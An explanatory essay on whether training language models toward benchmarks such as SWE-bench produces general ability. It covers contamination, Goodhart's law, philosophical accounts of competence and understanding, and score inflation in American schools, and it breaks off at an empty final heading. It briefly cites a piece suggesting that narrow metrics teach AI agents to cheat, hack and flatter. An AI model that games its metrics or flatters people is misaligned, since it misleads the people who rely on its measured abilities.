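# Does training AI models towards benchmarks produce general ability or only high scores on the measured tasks?

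## How benchmarks shape the training of AI models

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. They also check the scores during development, and choose data, training tasks and finished models partly by what raises them. A high score alone therefore does not show whether a model has become more able in general or mainly better at the kind of task the benchmark contains.

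Machine learning relies on tests because a learning program extracts a rule from examples, and no proof can establish that the rule will hold for new examples. Benjamin Recht, in *Benchmarking Culture*, even argues that the discipline has no foundation beyond evaluation, and that researchers persuade one another by sharing data and showing results. The textbook he wrote with Moritz Hardt, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), describes the standard procedure. A researcher splits a dataset in two, builds a model on the training set and measures it on the test set. Research groups then compete for the best score on the same test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new algorithm now counts as an advance largely because it beats the best earlier score.

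Benchmark results can redirect a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how the AI methods of 1987 failed to beat simple statistical ones on a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which contributed to a long decline in interest and funding. A neural network's win on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet reversed the decline in 2012. Today's language model developers compete largely outside the peer-reviewed literature. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) observes that they now establish the standing of their models mainly in press releases and company blog posts, where they choose which benchmarks to highlight. This gives companies an obvious reason to want high scores on those benchmarks.

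### A benchmark for fixing bugs

SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software, shows how the parts of a benchmark fit together. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

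For each task, the model receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the code from before the repair (438,000 lines on average), and must produce an edit. The edit counts as a success if all the associated tests pass. These include at least one test that the human repair turned from failing to passing, and typically some fifty more that check whether anything else broke. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes as a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%. The two scores are not directly comparable because the subset differs from the full set. Nobody doubts that there was a large rise, but people dispute what it consists of.

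### How developers make a model

Training a language model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict how each text in a very large corpus continues. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual continuation more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate example answers, such as good replies to questions or correct repairs of code. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task itself, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

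Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, described this last process in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model may take many thousands of steps to produce a solution. The solution is then graded, and training applies that one grade to every step. Developers call such a task, together with its grader and the surrounding software, an environment.

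Sutskever also pointed to a difference between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In pre-training, developers didn't have to think hard about which data to use, because they used all of it. (This is slightly simplified, since they do filter their corpora.) In reinforcement learning, they have to choose which environments to build from an enormous range, and benchmarks are an easy place to look for ideas.

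### From the score back to the training

The simplest way for a benchmark to influence a model is selection. A team trains several versions and keeps the one that scores best, without training on any test items. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt gives the example of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. For years, researchers tested neural network designs on CIFAR-10 and scaled up the promising ones for ImageNet.

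Picking the model version with the highest benchmark score tends to overstate its ability, even when everybody behaves well, because scores on a finite test depend partly on luck and the top scorer is likely to have been lucky. Suppose twenty versions of a model all have a true success rate of 50%, and a team tests each on 500 tasks. If their luck is independent, the best of the twenty will score about 54% on average, though it is no better than the rest. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* makes the same point about repeated use of a test set, which makes the chosen model's error look smaller than it is, sometimes by a lot.

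A developer can also choose training data that resembles the test, as Jimenez and colleagues openly did. They gathered 19,000 pairs of issues and repairs from 37 other Python projects, by much the same procedure, and used them to fine-tune CodeLlama, a freely available model. None of the 37 projects appears in the benchmark, so they trained on the test task (the kind of task a benchmark contains) without using the benchmark's actual items. They did this because the unmodified model could not follow the instructions and tended to produce placeholder text or unrelated code. The larger of their two fine-tuned models wrote edits in a usable format 54% of the time, against 43% for Claude 2, but resolved only 0.70% of the tasks, against Claude 2's 1.97%. These are different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, but it does suggest that a model can learn to format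 its answers well before it learns to get them right. Researchers have since measured how much of a score such preparation can account for.

The same collection method would work for reinforcement learning, because the tests in a code repository with a known bug can automatically grade a model's fix. It is harder to establish whether companies build environments with particular benchmarks in mind. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams that produce new environments. He thinks these teams take inspiration from evaluations, perhaps inadvertently, because they want the model to look good on release day and ask what training would help. He gives the example of competitive programming, where contestants solve short algorithmic puzzles under a time limit. A developer who wants a good result there collects every existing problem, generates variations, and trains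 the model on all of them.

Contamination is the presence of test items or close equivalents in the training data. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of it by comparing models' performance on tasks from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had curated, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The tasks come from public code that many AI developers train on, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or verbatim details of the problem text, for some of the tasks. *The Automated Understudy*, a critical commentary on benchmarks, adds that one of these models, Gemini 3 Flash, could do so when given only a task's ID number.

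OpenAI's audit also found a fault that lowers scores. Models often failed a little over a quarter of the tasks in the set, and at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. This fault probably interacts with memorization, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that an equally competent model without that memory would fail. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but *The Automated Understudy* reports that the company withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because roughly 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. In the eight months before the withdrawal, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

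Of these practices, only contamination is plainly a mistake. The others are ordinary engineering, and developers have become good at them. Nathan Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that it is much clearer how to do it than how to create a meaningful benchmark at the frontier.

### How far an ability can carry

If a developer trains a model until it does well on SWE-bench, whether its ability counts as general depends on how much the test tasks differ from those in the benchmark.

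| Where one tests the model | What that means for bug fixing |
|---|---|
| Held-out items of the same benchmark | Issues from the same 12 projects that nobody used in training |
| Altered items | The same issues with the report reworded or the variables renamed |
| A related benchmark | Java in place of Python, or adding a feature in place of a repair |
| Another domain | Finding the faulty step in a mathematical proof or a contract |
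| Real work | A vague complaint from a customer about a company's private code |

Psychologists and educators call it near transfer when training improves performance on tasks that closely resemble the trained ones, and far transfer when the tasks differ in content, format or setting. The top of the table is near transfer, the bottom is far transfer, and the middle is debatable. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists several benchmarks related to SWE-bench, including a Java version, which keeps the repair task but changes the language; a version with visual material for faults in user interfaces; and FEA-Bench, which changes the task to building new features.

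Real work also differs from benchmarks in ways the table doesn't list. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. At work, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

Each step down the table involves some distribution shift, a difference between the kind of inputs a model was trained on and the kind it is given later. Shifts can occur even within a single benchmark. In SWE-bench, 32% of the issues from the plotting library matplotlib contain images, compared with 2% of issues overall, so a model trained on the other projects faces a different mix of inputs on matplotlib.

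A shift hurts performance when the model has been relying on a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. For example, a model might learn that the function named in the issue is nearly always the one to edit. That rule would work for popular projects with tidy bug reports but fail when a customer describes only the symptom. A model that uses the shortcut can get the same benchmark score as one that traces the fault.

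### Goodhart's law and the dispute over its size

The general reason to distrust benchmark scores is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s about monetary policy. People usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". As long as nobody works on the score directly, it rises mostly because ability rises. Once people do work on it, they find easier ways to raise it than improving ability, as schools did with exams long before language models existed. The score then rises by more than the ability it is meant to measure, which is called score inflation.

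Goodhart's law does not specify how much of a gain in a benchmark score reflects a gain in ability. If a score rises by thirty points, the underlying ability may have risen by the equivalent of twenty-five points, or of two. People who fully accept the law can therefore still disagree about whether training towards benchmarks yields mostly narrow gains, mostly general gains, or gains whose breadth depends on how the training is done.

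Sutskever gives the best-known argument that the gains are narrow. In November 2025 he found it puzzling that models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind. As an example, he described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He offered Patel two possible explanations. One is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other is that developers take inspiration from evaluations when they design training environments, and that models, he thinks, generalise far worse than people do.

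Sutskever illustrated the second explanation with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models are like the first student, only more so.

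I'd not lean too heavily on the students.

The student with 100 hours of practice does better later because of something they had before they started practicing, which Sutskever calls the "it" factor. The story supports only the claim that the more directly someone has prepared for a test, the less their score reveals about their other abilities. It doesn't imply that the other student learned nothing of wider use from 10,000 hours of practice. Patel also objected that pre-training might amount to the 10,000 hours, because it includes so much data that it provides the practice without separate training.

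Sutskever's account remains a conjecture. His claim about how companies choose training environments is partly hearsay, and he has a stake in the matter because his own company is betting on new research over more of the current approach. His account depends mostly on the claim that models generalise weakly. If they generalised well, it would hardly matter that developers took training tasks from benchmarks, because the models would improve at other tasks too.

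Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that any benchmark is specific, finite and tied to a context, and so cannot stand for general ability. Their objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures, and does not address what training towards the test does to a model. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, an opinion piece in Social Europe, suggests that each new round of optimisation may distort a model's performance elsewhere, but presents this as a suspicion that nobody can currently confirm.

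Hardt is the main defender of the view that benchmarks drive progress. He concedes nearly all of the critics' points, including Goodhart's law, and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt (2026), *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that they worked anyway because their main scientific product is the ranking of models, and the scores themselves matter less. His Max Planck Institute essay supports this with evidence from image recognition. Accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models largely holds from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, and from ImageNet to many other datasets. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could apart from its size. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch,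 the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The model designs kept their ImageNet ranking on the new dataset, which suggests that years of competition had not mainly rewarded tricks that suit ImageNet. But the ImageNot researchers trained every design from scratch on the new data, so they showed that the better designs learn better from both datasets, without testing whether a finished model can carry its ability to an unfamiliar task. Users of a language model depend on that ability.

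Hardt himself doubts that the old stability of rankings extends to language models. Developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems human exams, also notes that rankings hold steady only among models with the same training data. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific preparation before comparing them. When a benchmark averages over many tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the top models. According to Quanta Magazine, Hardt considers current benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

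Sutskever's own remarks support the remaining position, that breadth of ability depends on how a model is trained. He told Patel that more pre-training makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly, but he did not claim the same for reinforcement learning. Patel saw two ways forward. Developers could build a much wider range of environments, or find a way for learning in one environment to improve performance in others. Both presuppose that narrowness comes from choices developers could make differently.

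Researchers could in principle test the three views by training copies of one model in different ways until they reach the same benchmark score, then testing each copy on tasks less and less like the benchmark. If gains are mostly narrow, every copy's performance should fall back towards the original model's. If they are mostly general, every copy should keep most of its improvement. If the breadth of the gains depends on the training method, some copies should keep more of their improvement than others.

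## Performance and understanding in philosophy

Two copies of a model can reach the same benchmark score and still differ in what they can do on other tasks. Linguists and philosophers studied this kind of difference long before language models existed. They disagree about what the difference consists of, and therefore about which further tests would reveal it.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native speaker of English may let slip "I swimmed yesterday", and most people get lost in a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another. They know the past tense of "swim" and how clauses work, but their attention or memory fails. By contrast, someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because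 they don't know the language.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to AI. Critics often warn that a machine may perform well without the competence. Firestone adds that a machine may also have the competence but perform badly. Babies, for instance, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed them an object floating without support, they stared at it longer than at an object resting on a surface. They apparently expected the floating object to fall, but were too clumsy to show this knowledge when handling toys.

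Some strange errors by image-recognition networks have a similar explanation. One network labelled a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", but this is less strange given that it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns with a few labels from the same list, people chose the network's label more often than chance.

Another of Firestone's cases is less clear. Many networks classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Researchers then trained networks on pictures in which texture did not indicate the answer, and these networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along but their training had never required it. But the researchers had to retrain them, so the result shows what such a network can learn, not that the original ones had a hidden competence.

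Firestone also describes a failure that no superficial obstacle seems to explain. Nine networks stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. People learned to solve one such problem from six examples, but the best network still did no better than chance after a million.

Both errors can affect the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified overstated a model's competence when the model remembered the original repair, and understated it when a faulty test rejected a correct repair. It is often harder to decide which obstacles are superficial. If a model solves a problem only when the prompt spells out the steps, one person may call the bare prompt an unfair obstacle, and another may say that finding the steps was the skill being tested. Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns of a further bias, which is to judge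 machines against an inflated picture of human abilities.

### Block's look-up machine

People who call a system competent assume that something inside it explains its answers, and that this matters. Behaviourists denied that it matters, because they held that intelligence is just a disposition to behave intelligently. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to refute them with an imaginary machine.

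Block started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool, so Block replaced the test, on the behaviourists' behalf, with a stricter standard under which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He used "intelligent" to mean capable of thought at all, not cleverer than somebody else.

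In Block's thought experiment, the number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would have given. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour.

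1. On the behaviourist view, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever a person types is intelligent.
2. A machine that looks up stored replies could have this capacity for conversations of any fixed length.
3. Such a machine has no intelligence. The wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them down.
4. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

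Block supports the claim that the machine has no intelligence with the example of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. The man copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who learns this stops crediting him with the brilliant play.

Block claims only that at least one way of producing the right answers, reading them off a list, doesn't count as intelligence. He does not require a machine to think as humans do, and he says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds work differently.

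*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. A more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the machine's lookup table works but needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

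Stuart Shieber's *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) turned this objection into a defence of the test. Suppose a judge draws 1,000 conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of them. A machine that could handle less than half of all possible conversations would do so well only about once in 10²⁷ attempts, so the judge can infer a general capacity from the sample. A machine that relied on memory alone would need a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber took an estimate of how much information the universe can hold, 10¹²⁰ bits, and raised it to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. Even a store of that size could cover only about 140 words of conversation, or less than a minute of speech.

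Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounted for the time signals take to cross the store. This cut the limit to about 27 seconds, assuming storage far denser than is realistic. For a store with a one-mile radius and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit was under six seconds.

Block had anticipated this objection and replied that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Shieber grants this. But a real system that can't store all the answers has to compute them from something much shorter than the table, which it can do only by using regularities that many conversations share.

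The structure may not be the one a tester hopes for, because shortcuts are also much shorter than the table. Block suggests that a modest store of conversations plus some tricks might do as well in a long test as most people, who get bored and ramble.

A machine that only looks up stored answers could pass a benchmark more easily than an open conversation, which has too many possible exchanges to store. The answer key to MMLU, with four options per question, takes up about 3.5 kilobytes, and someone could build a look-up machine for it in an afternoon.

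John Searle's Chinese room (1980) resembles Block's machine but makes a different point. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. He answers written questions from people outside as well as a native speaker would. Searle concludes that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. His argument concerns whether the symbols mean anything to the system that handles them. Searle stipulates that the answers are good whatever the questions, so the argument doesn't address whether abilities transfer to new tasks. If he is right, a model could carry its abilities to every new task and still understand nothing in his sense.

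### Understanding as an ability

Gilbert Ryle, whom Block names as an opponent, thought it was a mistake to look for intelligence behind the performance. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A person may be able to recite the rules of chess and still play badly. Playing well also cannot consist in consulting a rule before each move, because a player can consult rules stupidly. The player would then need another rule for consulting the first ones well, and so on without end.

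Ryle, however, distinguished intelligent performance from performance that is merely reliable. He held that drill produces habits, in which each performance repeats the last, while training produces skills, which people show by correcting slips and adjusting to new circumstances. On this view, a single correct answer is weak evidence of skill, so a tester has to vary the circumstances.

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills applies a similar idea to understanding why something is so. According to Hills, a programmer who understands why a program crashes when it opens an empty file can follow somebody else's explanation of the crash, explain it in her own words, and infer the crash from its cause and the cause from the crash. She can also do this in similar cases, and might predict that the program will crash on a file that contains only blank lines. Someone who has only heard from a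 colleague that empty files cause crashes knows the reason but may be able to do none of this.

Other philosophers think that such abilities are only signs of understanding, which is itself a grasp of how facts depend on one another. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding requires grasping the explanatory and other connections within a whole body of information, so no number of isolated truths is enough. Stephen Grimm emphasises dependence, particularly seeing how a change in one thing would alter another. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), also thinks of understanding as a connected whole but doesn't require every part of it to be true. For example, physicists understand gases partly through a model whose molecules take up no space, though real molecules do.

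The weak point of these accounts is the word "grasp". If grasping a dependence includes being able to say what would happen if things were different, the grasp theorist is also describing an ability. If it doesn't, it is hard to tell what the word adds. The two views disagree about a system that answers a great many such questions correctly using a patchwork of unrelated rules. On an ability account, the system understands to the extent that it can answer correctly. Kvanvig would object that it has no grasp of what connects the answers. A tester could look for the patchwork by asking overlapping questions, because unrelated rules are likely to contradict each other somewhere.

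### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Ability and grasp are both states that a learner has already reached, while the AI researcher François Chollet is more interested in how the learner got there. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks require. His reason is that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a particular task, through unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, without making it any better at generalising.

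For a single task, the heart of his formula is:

skill × GD / (P + E)

Chollet defines the terms using what he calls the solution, the shortest program that performs the task well enough. P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. (Chollet describes GD in prose as the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.) If the simplest program that fits the training examples also passes the test, GD is zero and the system gets no credit for passing.

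The full formula averages over all the tasks in the chosen range:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the required skill level, ω is the value the evaluator places on it, C is a course of training, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The sum Σ includes only the courses that bring the system up to the required level, so a system that reaches it only some of the time scores lower.

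Suppose two people, Mira and Tomas, each solve 18 of 20 puzzles of a kind that neither had seen a month before. Both started with the same relevant knowledge (P = 0.2), and skill counts as 1 for both to keep the arithmetic simple. Mira studied a few examples that were not much like the test, so her experience (E) is 0.2 and her generalization difficulty (GD) is 0.6. Tomas worked through several books of puzzles very similar to the test, so his E is 0.6 and his GD is 0.2. Dividing GD by P + E gives 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for Mira and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for Tomas. By this measure, Mira is six times as intelligent as Tomas on this task, although they solved the same number of puzzles.

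Sutskever's two students of competitive programming differ in much the same way. But applying the comparison to an AI model also requires deciding what counts as the student. In Chollet's scheme, the intelligent system is the training procedure, and the finished network is a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence. A benchmark score therefore measures what the training procedure produced. A model that learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt is arguably a learner too, in which case all its pre-training counts as part of its priors.

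Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. In practice, Chollet advises comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, limiting how much they can practise, and using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. He built a test called ARC on these principles. Each task shows about three solved examples of a coloured-grid puzzle, and the test-taker must construct the answer to a new one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a benchmark tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

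*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion, supports the definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. The definition also treats expertise oddly, giving almost no credit to a system that could do a job well before any training. That is reasonable for studying learning but of little interest to somebody who needs the job done.

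### What would count as evidence

Someone who sees only a high score would need different further evidence on each of these accounts.

| What matters on the account | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Competence behind the performance | Whether the score changes when one removes unfair obstacles and unfair help |
| The way a system produces its answers | Internal structure, such as stored replies or a procedure that computes them |
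| Ability | Correct answers in changed cases, and explanations in the system's own words |
| Grasp of how facts depend on each other | Answers to many related what-if questions that cohere |
| Efficiency in acquiring skill | The speed of learning on a task that is new to the system and its developers |

Evidence about whether someone understands a task can conflict. A student might divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying, with no idea why this works. Asked to divide three-quarters by one-eighth, she would correctly answer 6, and she would get any other pair of fractions right too.

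She is competent in the procedure, and the test overstates her competence only if her teacher takes it to measure something more. Block's argument doesn't count against her, because she computes her answers rather than looking them up in a list. Ryle could say that she knows how to divide fractions, as long as she notices her slips and can handle a whole number. But she doesn't understand, in Hills's sense, why the answer is 6, because she can't explain it. She also lacks the grasp that Kvanvig requires, because she doesn't connect the rule with anything else she knows about numbers. The test reveals almost nothing about her on Chollet's definition. If her teacher gave her the rule, she hardly had to generalise, and one would learn more by inventing a new operation and counting how many examples she needs to work it out.

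Her rule works for every division of fractions, so it isn't a shortcut, and held-out items with new fractions would never reveal her lack of understanding. She is more likely to get stuck when asked how many eighth-litre glasses she can fill from three-quarters of a litre of water, because the question doesn't mention division. A language model could likewise have a rule that works reliably far beyond the items in a benchmark but be unable to recognise when a task calls for it.

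## Teaching to the test in schools

Schools prepared pupils for fixed tests long before developers prepared language models for benchmarks. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) reports that at least 29 American states had minimum competency tests by the end of the 1970s, and that pupils typically had to pass them to finish high school. Later programmes also used the scores to judge teachers and schools, and a school that did badly could have its staff replaced. Researchers call tests with such consequences high-stakes.

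The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity they use it to monitor. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but would lose their value once the scores became the goal. Campbell's law, as his claim is now known, resembles Goodhart's law but adds that the activity itself suffers, so a school that chases scores may teach worse as well as look better than it is.

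### Comparing gains on two tests

Suppose a mathematics curriculum has 100 topics, and the state test covers the same 20 every year. The average pupil knows half of the tested topics and half of the others, and so scores 50%. Then the state starts closing schools with low scores, and teachers spend more time on the tested topics and less on the others. Four years later, the average pupil knows 18 of the 20 tested topics but only 37 of the other 80. The average score has risen from 50% to 90%, but the average pupil knows only five more topics than before, 55 instead of 50.

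A researcher couldn't learn this from the state's own results, but could find out by giving pupils a second test on 20 topics drawn at random from the whole curriculum. Pupils would score about 55% on it, up from about 50% four years earlier. That is a gain of 5 points without any preparation by teachers, compared with 40 points on the state test they prepared pupils for, so only an eighth of the improvement carries over.

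The teachers in this example only reallocated their time. Ho and Polikoff also list coaching, which includes drilling pupils in a test's usual question formats, and cheating. Every tested topic in the example belongs in the curriculum, so a badly chosen test didn't cause the inflation. Daniel Koretz, who led much of the research on score inflation, argued in Education Week (2008) that even when a test covers the right material, scores inflate if people neglect other material the test is supposed to represent. To do this, they must be able to predict what will be tested, and Koretz observed that they usually can.

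Tests use different scales, so researchers divide each gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. A rise of 20 points on a test with a standard deviation of 40 is a gain of 0.5 standard deviations. To give a sense of scale, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) cites an experiment in Tennessee in which third-graders in small classes scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in reading than those in large ones.

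Scores can rise more on one test than on another without being inflated, because the tests may cover different material or pupils may try harder on the one that counts. The main studies differ in how well they rule out these explanations.

### Score inflation in four school systems

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. Third-graders' mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year when the district switched tests, but by 1990 the typical school's published score was as high as it had been in 1986. The researchers then gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school's mathematics score on it had fallen from 4.25 to 3.83, or by about four months of schooling. The average American third-grader scored 3.7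 at that time of year. The pupils of 1990 had evidently learned things that helped on the new test but not on the old one, though the two tests looked much alike.

The reading results were less clear. Scores on the old test had also fallen by about four months, but the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990 because the district's published reading scores had never recovered.

To check whether pupils had scored lower because they didn't try on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of the district's current test, with different questions of the same kinds and no consequences. These pupils' scores differed from their official results by no more than a month of schooling. Lack of effort therefore doesn't explain the drop, although the pupils may have benefited from having sat the official test a few weeks earlier. The result also shows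 that new questions of the same kinds didn't reveal the score inflation, which appeared only on a different test.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the evidence for score inflation is thin and that nobody can identify the 1991 district or its tests. The researchers had promised the district confidentiality, and another district had withdrawn weeks before testing because it feared exposure. But later studies named the places and the tests.

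After Kentucky introduced a new state test, its average index for twelfth grade rose from 27.9 to 38.4 in a single year (Education Week, 1994). In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of such gains was real learning by comparing the state's results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP is a federal test that samples pupils in each state and has no consequences for them or their schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. In mathematics, the state gains were roughly four times as large as those on NAEP. Kentucky's test included written answers and practical tasks, so score inflation isn't limited to multiple-choice tests. In a survey by Koretz, Barron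 and colleagues, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), teachers attributed the early gains much more to familiarity with the test and preparation for it than to better knowledge or skills.

Texas published its test questions each year and wrote new ones in a similar style. Klein and colleagues found that from 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, similar to the rise in the rest of the country. The exception was fourth-grade mathematics, where Texas clearly outpaced the nation on NAEP too, though its gains on the state test were larger still.

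Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on a different mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). But the correlation between the schools' averages on the two tests was only 0.02, although averages normally agree better than individual scores do. This could happen if some schools had prepared for the state test much more than others, which would change the ranking of the schools without much changing the ranking of pupils within each one. The researchers warn that the 20 schools were not a representative sample. Hardt has a similar worry about ranking language models whose developers have prepared them differently.

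In 1996–97 Chicago began to hold back third-, sixth- and eighth-graders who did badly on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, and threatened the staff of low-scoring schools with dismissal. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compares Chicago's scores with earlier trends and with those of other Midwestern cities, and estimates that the policy raised Iowa test scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. Chicago's pupils made no comparable jump on a state test with lower stakes.

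Jacob also compared pupils' gains across types of question. On identical mathematics questions, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills such as computation, but by 1.7 points for estimation, interpreting data and solving word problems. In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but nearly twice as much on the last fifth of the test as on the first fifth, which he takes as a sign that they were now trying until the end. Random guessing could explain at most about 15% of the gains.

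Chicago's pupils did learn something, since a child who can now add fractions has gained a skill. But treating their scores as a measure of general mathematical ability would overestimate the improvement. Jacob adds that scores on the state test kept rising in absolute terms, which may mean that pupils had not given up much other learning in exchange.

The discrepancy also appears nationally, though it is smaller than in these cases. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations every two years and NAEP scores by 0.014, so about three-quarters of the rise didn't appear on NAEP. The paper says the gap could come from score inflation, or more innocently from schools teaching what their state asks them to teach while NAEP covers other things.

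### Evidence of real gains

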